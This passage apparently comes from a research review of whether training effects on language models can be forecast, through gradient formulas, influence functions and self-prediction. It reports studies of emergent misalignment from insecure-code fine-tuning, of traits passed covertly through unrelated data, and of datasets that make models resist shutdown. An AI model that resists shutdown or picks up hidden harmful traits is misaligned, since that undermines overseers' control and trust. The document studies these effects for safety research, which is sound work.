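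If the correct answer is equally likely to be 0 or 2, a head that isn't given the label should be unable to predict the direction of the change better than chance. If it does better, the input probably contains a clue to the label. The head can still show knowledge of its network by predicting the size of the change, which averages 0.2 for the network with equal weights and 0.425 for the other.

Results at different levels of access are easiest to interpret together. If a head succeeds when it receives all the weights but fails when it receives only activations, it can do the arithmetic but can't recover the weights from the activations. If it fails in both cases, it hasn't learned the formula. Success when given the weights is not evidence of self-knowledge, since an outsider with the same weights could match it.

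The experimenter should also train a predictor that sees only the example, the label, the learning rate and the probe input. Singh and colleagues showed the need for this control when they re-examined an experiment in which language models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. In a small network, an input-only predictor can learn typical outputs and a typical kernel if all the test networks learned the same task. If it predicts as well as the head, the test cases are too uniform, and the experimenter needs networks that differ more. Shuffling which outcome goes with which case, as Tomaszewski did,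 should also eliminate the head's advantage.

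## Whether gradient calculations still predict training in large language models

Anyone with a language model's weights can calculate a first-order forecast for it, just as an outside predictor can for a small network. These calculations provide a baseline for language models' self-forecasts and show how well the formulas for small networks apply to large ones. The experiments below include no frontier models, and the largest model whose gradient forecast researchers compared with real training has 14 billion weights.

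### The three factors in a one-step change

To choose the next token, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of a small gradient step on these probabilities as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

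Here $\pi(x')$ lists the model's probabilities on another prompt $x'$. The residual $G$ on the training prompt $x$ is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token $y$. The tangent kernel $K$ is now a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, because the residual for one token can also move the logit of another. $A$ turns changes in logits into changes in log probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by $\pi(x')$.

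Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% on the training prompt, and the second token is correct. The residuals are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Assume a simple kernel in which each logit on the other prompt responds only to the same token's residual, with a value of 1. A learning rate of 0.1 then changes the three logits by −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02. If the probabilities on the other prompt are 20%, 20% and 60%, the average logit change weighted by those probabilities is −0.008. Subtracting this average gives log probability changes of −0.042, +0.078 and −0.012. The second token's probability rises from 20% to about 21.6%.

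A real training response has many tokens, and the full formula adds up the effects of all of them. The kernel depends on the responses as well as the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, keeps the calculation manageable by following only the first token of the response.

Ren and Sutherland note that the kernel usually changes slowly during fine-tuning with a small learning rate, which should make fine-tuning easier to forecast than training from scratch. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the log probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

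According to the formula, training on a response should also raise the probability of similar responses, through the kernel, but every other response should lose probability because the total must stay at 1. As the model learns the training response, the residual shrinks and the upward effect on similar responses weakens. The measurements fit this account. Rephrased versions of the training response became more likely at first and then less likely, while random strings of words became less likely throughout. Responses to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even when the model was given a question they didn't belong to. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this causes some hallucinations.

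The factor $A$ can produce stranger results when training makes a response less likely. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and a training step lowers the third token's probability by changing the logits directly, with a learning rate of 1. The third logit falls by 0.95, while the first two rise by 0.8 and 0.15, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%, so the second token loses over a third of its probability even though its logit rose.

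Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They looked for it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the other. None of the responses they tracked, including the preferred ones, became more likely during DPO. The lost probability went to the response that was already most likely under the model, whose log probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

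These results are good evidence that the formula identifies the right forces in small language models. But the main experiments check whether whole groups of curves move in the directions the formula suggests, which is easier than forecasting how much one response will change. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the same framework to a form of reinforcement learning in which the training responses change at every iteration, so a forecaster would also have to predict what the model will write.

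### Traits that spread through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

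Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough step on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, if the two started from the same weights. With squared error the argument takes a few lines. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta_T$. On any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta_T$. If the student takes a gradient step with the teacher's output as the correct answer, its weights change by

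$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_T\big)\,\nabla f(x)$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_T\big)^2$$

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change for any input. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on some loss, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same, even though the student never saw the teacher's training data.

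A network with one hidden value and two outputs is enough to show how training one output can change the other. The hidden value is the input times a weight $w$, and the outputs multiply it by $a$ and by $b$. All three weights start at 1. The teacher takes one training step on its first output, with an input of 1, a correct answer of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The step raises $a$ and $w$ to 1.1, so the first output rises from 1 to 1.21. The second output also rises, from 1 to 1.1, because it depends on $w$ too.

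A student with the original weights now takes one step on only the second output, whose correct answer is 1.1. Its $w$ and its first output both rise to 1.01. If it continues until the second output is correct, the first reaches about 1.05. If a different student started with the same outputs but computed each from its own hidden value, the same training would leave its first output at 1. The transfer therefore depends on internal structure that can't be inferred from the starting outputs, just as the update does in the pairs of networks with equal outputs.

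The theorem doesn't give a minimum size for the transfer, and it covers only one small step. In the experiments with numbers, the student takes many steps, and the teacher has the student's own weights plus an extra instruction, so these experiments match the theorem's conditions only loosely.

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer in language models is fragile. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, using 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices whose size depends on the rank. In Qwen, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins never transferred. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

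The transfer also depended on the prompt. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt that had accompanied the training data, the figure was 12.9%. The results with full training don't contradict the theorem, since a very small transfer would satisfy it. But a developer could not have predicted from first-order reasoning alone which of these runs would produce a noticeable preference.

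### Forecasting a fine-tuning run from its first step

Research on emergent misalignment provides a more direct test. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated what the first step of such fine-tuning would do to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion weights, and then fine-tuned the model.

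The forecast concerned 195 pairs of written answers to questions unrelated to code. Each pair contained a misaligned answer and an aligned one of similar length. The log probability of the first minus that of the second gives a margin, which rises as the model comes to favour the misaligned answer. Nadaf computed how fast the first step would move each margin, fine-tuned the model three times with different random seeds, and measured the margins at six points. These are some of the results for insecure code, with the correlations taken over 75 groups of related questions:

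| Training step | Average rise in margin | Correlation with first-step forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.4 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 0.79 |
| 375 | 39.5 | 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.79 means that the first step accounts for about 62% of the variation between groups of questions, which is impressive for a calculation made before training. But about 95% of the average rise had happened by step 20, so forecasting the margins at step 375 was barely harder than forecasting them at step 20.

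Most of the forecast was also not specific to insecure code. Nadaf ran the same procedure on the same code presented as teaching material for a security course, which is much less likely to cause broad misalignment. The first-step readings for the two datasets correlated at 0.99, and each predicted the other dataset's results nearly as well as its own. Some questions have margins that move easily under any training. A forecaster that used only this fact would score well, as a forecaster with the average kernel does in the small-network test.

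The first step raised the margin more for insecure code than for the teaching version in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both. Ordinary helpful chat pointed towards the misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did, so the absolute size of the measurement could not be used to identify dangerous data.

The margins also did not match what the fine-tuned models wrote when they answered freely. A judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf's calculation predicted changes in the probabilities of fixed answers quite well, but it would have been a poor way to choose the safer dataset.

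### Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions need the inverse curvature as well as gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) explains that researchers approximate this inverse in language models by adding damping to the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the curvature that is never negative because it treats the model's outputs as linear in the weights.

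That matrix is still far too large, so a method called K-FAC ignores the interactions between layers and describes each layer with two smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients of the loss at its outputs vary together. For a layer connecting 1,024 units to 1,024 others, the full matrix would have about a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about a million each. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one.

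Heo and colleagues contributed a way to compress the stored gradients, since a single example's gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes. On GPT-2, a small language model, they checked the compressed estimates against retraining. On OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, they checked them against uncompressed EK-FAC estimates. Agreement on the OLMo 2 models shows that compression preserves the estimate, but it is not evidence that the estimate matches real training.

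In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence estimates find sentences that matter to a model. They trained models with the small and medium GPT-2 designs (roughly 125 and 350 million weights) on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, they trained one model on the full text and one on text without the relevant sentences. They kept only the questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, so the removed sentences, as a group, had clearly affected the answers.

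They then used three estimates to rank the training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed group. With the largest amount of text, the best estimate scored 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best scores were 35% in one collection of text and 26% in another. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and the method that ignored curvature was the weakest. A standard keyword search scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence estimate on most of the other tests.

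Some of the apparent mistakes may be real influences. A model might learn part of what it needs for "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and these sentences are far more common than those that mention both. The experiment doesn't show how much each sentence contributed, because the researchers removed sentences in groups and trained only one model per setting. But it does show that influential sentences are often indirectly relevant, so a low score isn't proof that the calculation failed.

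Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) tested the direction of the predicted effects. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most increase or decrease abstention (declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer). They then retrained four models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, counting the selected examples twice or leaving them out, and kept the data order fixed.

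Doubling the supposedly helpful examples and deleting the supposedly harmful ones should both have increased abstention. Neither did so reliably, and some effects went the wrong way. Other weightings didn't produce the expected pattern either. This is strong evidence against using the estimates to forecast retraining, though the test went beyond what the theory covers. The researchers changed 2.5% of the data at once, while an influence function describes the effect of a tiny change to one example. They also measured how often the model abstained, while the estimates concerned the probabilities of fixed responses.

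When Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in the examples selected by the rankings with abstentions, the model abstained more often, and the increase was larger than with randomly chosen examples. A ranking can apparently identify examples that could change the model a lot even if it wrongly predicts the effect of removing them.

### Answer format and subject matter

The cosine similarity between two examples' gradients indicates whether a small plain gradient step on one will raise or lower the loss on the other. Researchers often use it to find training data that teaches a particular skill. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity depends more on the form of the answer than on the skill.

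Kim and colleagues took questions from five tests, including school mathematics, science and general knowledge, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: two-way choices such as true or false, choices among four options, and structured computer text. Different tests in the same class of format had a similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while the same test in two different classes had a similarity of about 0. The pattern held across several families of models with 1 billion to 13 billion weights, and at every stage of training they examined.

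These results are evidence against treating gradient similarity as a measure of shared subject matter, not against first-order forecasts. They suggest that a small step on mathematics questions with lettered answers would lower the loss on science questions with lettered answers but hardly change the loss on mathematics questions with true-or-false answers. A person asked to forecast these side effects would probably guess the opposite. Kim and colleagues also accept that data in a matching format often improves test scores.

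Experimenters who test whether a language model can forecast its own updates should vary the format and subject of the questions independently. Otherwise the model could score well by detecting that two questions look alike.

### One passage in a pre-training run

Measuring the effect of one example on a finished language model takes two full training runs. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with 32 small GPT-2 models (124 million weights each), trained from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch with one containing a 194-token passage. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical before that step and deterministic after it, so any later difference between them came from that row.

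The main comparison used two passages, one about a real person and one about an invented person, in otherwise identical training rows. Speck and Shepard measured how much better models predicted each passage when they had trained on it than when they had trained on the other one. Fifty steps later, the advantage was 0.044 nats for the real person and 0.039 for the invented one, and it appeared in all eight seeds for both passages. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of the loss, so this is roughly 4% more probability per token. At the last step, they could not detect an advantage for either passage.

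The evidence for forgetting is better for the invented person than for the real one. For the invented person, the final comparison could detect an advantage of 0.025 nats, well below the original 0.039. For the real person, the smallest detectable advantage was 0.079 nats, almost twice the original effect, so the entire effect could have remained without being detected.

The weights remained different through the end of training, when the distance between a run with the new row and an otherwise identical run without it had reached 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. Yet the loss hardly rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights, so the models were much more alike than that distance suggests. A forecast about weights can therefore stay correct for much longer than a forecast about outputs. A forecast that the model would predict the passage better could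 have been correct at step 250 and wrong by the end of training, when a forecast that its weights would be different was still correct.

### From one step to a finished model

The effect of an example on a finished model depends on every step that comes after it. If a change to one batch alters the weights by a small amount $\delta$, each later plain gradient step multiplies that difference by a matrix:

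$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the curvature and $\eta_t$ the learning rate at step $t$. In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature stays at 0.01, about 61% of the difference remains after 50 steps and almost none after 9,300. If the product is 0.0001, 99.5% remains after 50 steps and 39% after 9,300. The difference grows where the curvature is negative, and it can also grow for a while if training reaches the edge of stability. These different rates may explain why the passage faded from Speck and Shepard's models while the weights stayed apart, but their optimiser wasn't plain gradient descent, so the formula is only a rough guide.

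Data order matters for the same reason. Suppose a one-weight model starts at 0 and trains on two examples with an input of 1, the first with a correct answer of 1 and the second with −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight ends at −0.25. In the opposite order, it ends at +0.25. An ordinary influence function can't account for this difference because it describes the minimum that training would reach after many passes over both examples, which is 0 in either order. Most of a language model's pre-training text appears only once or a few times during training.

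Unrolling methods deal with the problem by following the actual sequence of training steps and multiplying the matrices along the way. They can account for the data order, the changing learning rate and the optimiser. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) is one such method. Sindlinger and colleagues write that unrolling could match leave-one-out retraining more closely but is hard to scale to many questions at once. The calculation also applies only to one particular run, so a forecaster can't do it in advance without knowing the order of the coming data, which a self-forecasting model usually wouldn't know.

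Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, which changes even the one-step forecast, because Adam's first step depends on the sign of each weight's gradient but hardly on its size. Suppose a linear model has a training input of (1, 0.01), a residual of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. A plain gradient step lowers the output on the training example by 0.100, and Adam's first step lowers it by 0.101. At the input (0, 1), however, the plain step lowers the output by 0.001 and Adam lowers it by 0.1. A forecast based on the plain tangent kernel would therefore be nearly right on the training example but would underestimate the side effect at (0, 1) by a factor of 100.

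After the first step, Adam combines the current gradient with running averages of earlier ones, so a forecaster needs those averages as well as the weights. A developer can easily look them up, but the model has no access to them during a forward pass.

With Adam, the first-order effect of a batch is also no longer the average of its examples' separate effects. If the loss on one example has a slope of 3 with respect to a weight and the loss on another has a slope of −2, Adam's first step lowers the weight by the full learning rate. Doubling the first slope doesn't change this step, but removing the first example reverses it.

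Larger batches usually reduce each example's share of the gradient, but that share can be much larger than one divided by the batch size. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, replacing one row of 256 changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of its length, over five times an equal share. A single row's gradient is much longer than the batch's because the rows' gradients partly cancel when averaged.

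### Whether influence agrees across model sizes

If the same examples mattered in small and large models, developers could use a cheap small model to forecast how data would affect an expensive large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models consistently across model sizes. It uses datamodels, which are simple functions that predict a trained model's behaviour from the examples in its training set.

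Kim and colleagues' results agree with this in one respect, since answer format mattered more than subject matter in OLMo models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Luo and colleagues' results varied more between models. The effect of rewriting the supposedly harmful examples kept growing late in training in some models, but in Gemma 3 4B rewriting them didn't produce the largest final change. The models came from different families, and the researchers suggest that differences in pre-training data may explain the variation, so size may not be the cause.

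Sindlinger and colleagues found that the evidence a model relied on could change as the model and its training text grew. K-FAC estimates suggested that their smaller models learned reflexives mainly from sentences containing them, while the larger ones drew more on related constructions. For the other three grammatical patterns, the share of direct examples changed only modestly. A small model may therefore be a reasonable guide to patterns that depend on a few fixed words, but a worse guide when a larger model can learn from indirect evidence. Even the larger models had only about 350 million weights.

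## How well language models forecast the results of training

Calculating gradients requires access to a model's weights. A developer without that access could instead ask a language model what training will do. Hunter and colleagues asked models about their own fine-tuning, and the answers were often wrong. Other researchers have tried training the forecaster, altering its activations, or using a larger model.

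### Training a model to forecast its own fine-tuning

The simplest way to forecast the results of training is to put some of the training examples into the prompt and then ask a question on another subject. A model tends to imitate examples in its prompt, so its answer is a guess at what it would say after training on them, and it takes little compute. The guess often fails for side effects, which developers most need to know about. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment, but putting insecure code in the prompt doesn't.

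Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme run by the AI company Anthropic, tried to repair this forecast through training. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one domain, such as bad career advice.
2. Ask the copy a question from another domain, such as finance, and record its answer.
3. Give the original model a prompt with some of the career examples, followed by the same finance question.
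4. Train the original model towards the copy's answer.

In the project's example, the copy recommends investing everything in the stock market, while the original model declines to give unethical advice. After training on many such pairs, the prompted model should answer as a fine-tuned copy would, even when nobody has fine-tuned a copy on the data in question.

The first experiment used 100 domains of slightly evil advice. The researchers trained the forecaster on 2,500 pairs drawn from 50 of these domains and tested it on pairs in which at least one domain was new. A judge model rated how evil each answer was from 0 to 100, and the forecaster's error was the typical gap between its ratings and those of the fine-tuned copies.

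The researchers compared the forecaster with the untrained model and with two shuffled baselines. One baseline took real answers from fine-tuned copies to questions in the right domain but mixed up which copy had given them, so it ignored the training data. The other kept the training data but mixed up the domains of the questions.

With a model of 4 billion weights, the trained forecaster beat all three. With 0.5 billion weights, it lost to both shuffled baselines, largely because its ratings were too high or too low overall. Even by correlation, which ignores that kind of error, it did no better than the baseline that ignored the training data. That baseline's correlation was almost perfect, so the small model's copies must have given much the same answers whichever domain they had trained on, leaving almost no effects specific to the training data for a forecaster to predict.

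The success at 4 billion weights is real but fairly easy to explain. All 100 domains contained bad advice, so a forecaster that noticed the pattern could apply it to a new domain. The researchers accept that a person might do just as well.

They therefore tried trivial preferences with no obvious connection, such as how someone apologises or how many books they read in a year. A forecaster with 14 billion weights did well on these, measured by both error and correlation. But the effects were still ones a person could guess. For instance, a model trained to say its dream job was being an artist also said it handled stress through creative activities.

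In one harder case, the training data gave Polish cities their former German names, such as Danzig, and the test asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive. The fine-tuned copy answered Poland and Germany. The untrained model, with the examples in its prompt, answered Ukraine and Russia. The trained forecaster, which had learned from unrelated pairs of domains, wrongly answered Belgium and Montenegro. It seems to have learned that fine-tuning would change the answers, but not what the new answers would be.

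The researchers also tried to reproduce effects that people would not expect, using nine published cases and new datasets about historical figures, broad personas and reversed facts. None produced a surprising effect in models of up to 14 billion weights, so the method remains untested on the cases where it would be most useful. The researchers suspected that their models were too small.

The project did not test whether a different model trained on the same pairs could forecast the copies' answers equally well. One might have done so, since both the examples and the answers are available to anyone. The results therefore show that a model can learn to forecast a full fine-tuning run, but not that it uses knowledge of itself to do so.

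### Making one gradient step imitate a prompt

Changing the update to match a prompt could also make the prompt a better forecast. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) looked for starting weights from which one gradient step on a passage would have the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt.

Their procedure takes a plain gradient step on the passage, then asks a question about it without showing the passage again. It compares the updated model's probabilities with those of the original model when the passage is in the prompt, and adjusts the starting weights to shrink the gap. This adjustment requires differentiating through the gradient step, which uses a lot of memory, and the researchers worked with a model of only 1 billion weights.

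These are the percentages of correct answers on two tests. SQuAD asks questions about short passages, and the WikiText test asks the model to continue an encyclopedia article:

| Test | Passage in prompt | One step, ordinary model | One step, adjusted weights | One step, adjusted LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.7 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| WikiText | 43.0 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

The adjusted weights closed 28% of the gap between stepping and prompting on SQuAD and 58% on WikiText. The last column restricts both the adjustment and the step to small LoRA matrices, which helped a lot on SQuAD. (These figures come from a version that used the correct answers as targets. The prompted answers gave nearly the same results.)

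The improvement was narrow. Adjusting the weights on WikiText and then fine-tuning on SQuAD raised the one-step score on SQuAD only from 47.3 to 47.8. A model prepared for an update on one passage also did worse than the ordinary model after updates on 16 passages, scoring 39.6 compared with 42.6.

Zhang and colleagues did not ask the model for a forecast or compare it with an outside predictor. They measured accuracy on the tests, not whether individual answers matched. But theirs is one of the few experiments on language models that examine a single gradient step. It also shows that the match between a prompt and an update depends partly on the starting weights, which training can change. A model could therefore become easier to forecast even if the forecaster does not improve.

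### Adding the data's average activation

A third approach changes the model's activations instead of its prompt or weights. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a model on each training example before fine-tuning, recorded the last token's activations in every layer, and averaged them over the examples. They then asked the model test questions while adding a scaled version of this average to its activations, and used its answers to forecast the results of a full fine-tuning run.

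The training data looked harmless but pushed the model towards a favourite animal, leader or place. For Qwen3-14B, these are the percentages of answers that named the target:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so the effect the method failed to forecast had little to do with the hidden bias. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name the panda, but 63.4% did.

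Even the good forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers tried several scaling factors and reported the best result. A developer who hadn't yet trained the model would not know which factor to choose. In a separate test on Reagan, the forecast was between 15% and 22% with a factor of 1 or 2. With a factor of 3, it was between 0% and 12%, and the model began to produce nonsense.

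Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on four harmless-looking or code datasets. Their forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

The comparison with outside predictors is not very informative either, because the researchers had already used keywords, language models and human readers to remove any examples that gave the bias away. A keyword search and GPT-4o, which judged the data by its meaning, both detected nothing in what remained.

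This method may also misjudge the size of an effect, because the effect of a gradient step depends on the residual, which an average activation doesn't contain. The average would be equally strong whether the model had everything or nothing left to learn from the data.

### Outside forecasts of surprising side effects

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of surprising cases. They used automated searches to write, rewrite or select datasets of about 150 questions and answers, then fine-tuned a model on each. They kept the datasets that made the model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One dataset of everyday questions made the model apologise repeatedly when criticised.

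The search produced 6,575 such datasets with a model that has only 1.7 billion weights. This is evidence against the Fellows researchers' suspicion that their models were too small, although a search can find rare cases that a few hand-picked datasets would miss. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

They then asked 21 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and say which of the eight behaviours each one caused. Most datasets caused more than one, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% on the same datasets. If only the behaviour the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and the model in 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

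The second set of figures is the better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could read the data. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the model would resist shutdown, and 67% of the datasets had that effect. A forecaster that always gave that answer, without reading the data, would have scored slightly more than the human experts. The 64 datasets were also chosen to cover a range of difficulty, so the 86% doesn't estimate how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do on ordinary fine-tuning data.

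Nobody asked the 1.7-billion-weight model to forecast its own training, so these forecasts all came from outsiders. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on the same datasets, 72% of the datasets caused the intended behaviour in all five. This suggests that an outsider often has enough information to make a forecast, since an effect that appears in every model depends mainly on the data.

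Self-knowledge could matter more for surprising effects. Of the datasets whose effects three language models had all predicted correctly, 84% produced the effect in all five of the other models, compared with 53% of those that none had predicted. Some of that difference may be noise, because a weak effect is more likely to disappear in at least one of five models. Still, a test of self-forecasting would do better to focus on datasets that affect only some models.

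### Forecasting a training curve

Language models can also forecast how quickly training will progress, which is easier to measure than a change in behaviour. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs. They showed forecasters each run's settings, a description, parts of the code and the first 20% of its curve, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve.

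Their skill score works like the one for the small-network test, but it uses absolute errors, and its baseline is a forecast that repeats the last observed value. A score of 0.66 means that the typical error was about a third as large as the baseline's. These are the results for the best language model and for LC-PFN, the best method that extrapolates the curve without reading anything about the experiment:

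| Runs | Best language model | LC-PFN or best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pre-training and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs published by the wider community | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Loss curves are smooth, so knowing about the experiment does little to help a model extrapolate them. Reward curves, which track a model's score as it learns by trial and error, are noisier, and seeing the experiment's description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill at forecasting them from 0.33 to 0.43. Complete curves from three similar past runs helped on loss curves too, reducing GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%.

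In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models and froze part of the network midway through half of the runs. The forecasters saw the first 20% of each training curve, before any freezing, and a description of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116.

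The cost estimate is impressive, but the 36 correct answers are less so. All the pairs tested the same change under different learning rates, schedules and random seeds, so one correct belief about freezing was enough to get every pair right.

Forecasters were much worse at predicting failure. Shortly before a run failed, the leading models ranked it as riskier than a healthy run about three times in four. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, language models caught 36% of failures, while a simpler statistical model caught 41%.

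Language models can learn to forecast training results from past runs. A model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on public training logs, forecast loss curves as well as Claude Opus 5. The same approach failed on reward curves, where a larger version became less accurate as it trained on more runs.

All of this is general knowledge about training. The forecasters were separate from the models in training and didn't read their weights, so no model was forecasting its own training. A loss curve shows how well a model will fit its data, but not which behaviours it will pick up during training.

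### How self-prediction training moves the target

Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, which *Strangers to Themselves* calls a fixed-point problem. Its experiments fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, such as how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The models learned to state the recorded rates, but the training had also changed their behaviour, so those rates were partly out of date.

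Suppose a model gives way to objections 60% of the time, and training it to state a rate $s$ changes its actual rate to $0.2 + 0.5s$. Training it to say 60% lowers its actual rate to 50%, and then training it to say 50% lowers the actual rate to 45%. If it is repeatedly trained to state its latest actual rate, the stated and actual rates converge to 40%. They would not converge if each correction changed the actual rate by more than the error it removed.

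The gains in *Strangers to Themselves* were also narrow. Training models to state how often they show a behaviour across a category of questions did not make them better at predicting their behaviour when they saw the exact questions. Training them to predict single answers improved those predictions but not their descriptions of general tendencies. The paper suggests that a single answer is available in the computation that produces it, but a rate over many situations isn't present in any one forward pass. If so, fine-tuning could only teach the rate as a memorised fact.

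The effect of a gradient step falls between a single answer and a general tendency. It depends on activations that a forward pass computes, but for two inputs: the training example and the example on which the experimenter measures the change.

Some researchers accept a little drift to save computation. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to answer questions such as whether a small edit to a prompt would change their answer. GPT-5.5 got such a question wrong even for a simple sum. It said that adding a misleading sentence would not change its answer, but the sentence changed it from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials.

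For most of their tasks, Zeng and colleagues measured the correct labels once, before training, assuming that small LoRA updates would leave behaviour mostly unchanged. They scored the finished models against new measurements so that changes in behaviour during training wouldn't distort the results. Training improved the average score in three families of models, but tests of transfer between models suggested that the gains didn't require privileged access to the model's own workings.

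Refreshing the labels would take far more compute if the model had to forecast its own training. In the Fellows project, the labels came from fine-tuned copies of the original model, so they describe how fine-tuning affects that model. Training on the labels changes the forecaster, and fine-tuning it might then have different effects. To check, the researchers would have to fine-tune a new copy of the forecaster for every domain after each round of training.

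### Reading an update that already exists

Several methods describe updates that training has already made. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026) trains an adapter on artificial weight changes with known descriptions. With the adapter attached, a fine-tuned model can describe its hidden behaviours or summarise facts it has learned.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a whole copy of Qwen3-14B, the reader, for a similar purpose. They made thousands of weight updates of 64 steps each, and each update taught one fact or one behaviour. They added each update to the reader's weights and trained the reader to describe the update's content. The prompt gave no clue to the subject. In some trials the update was empty or random, and the reader had to report that it found nothing.

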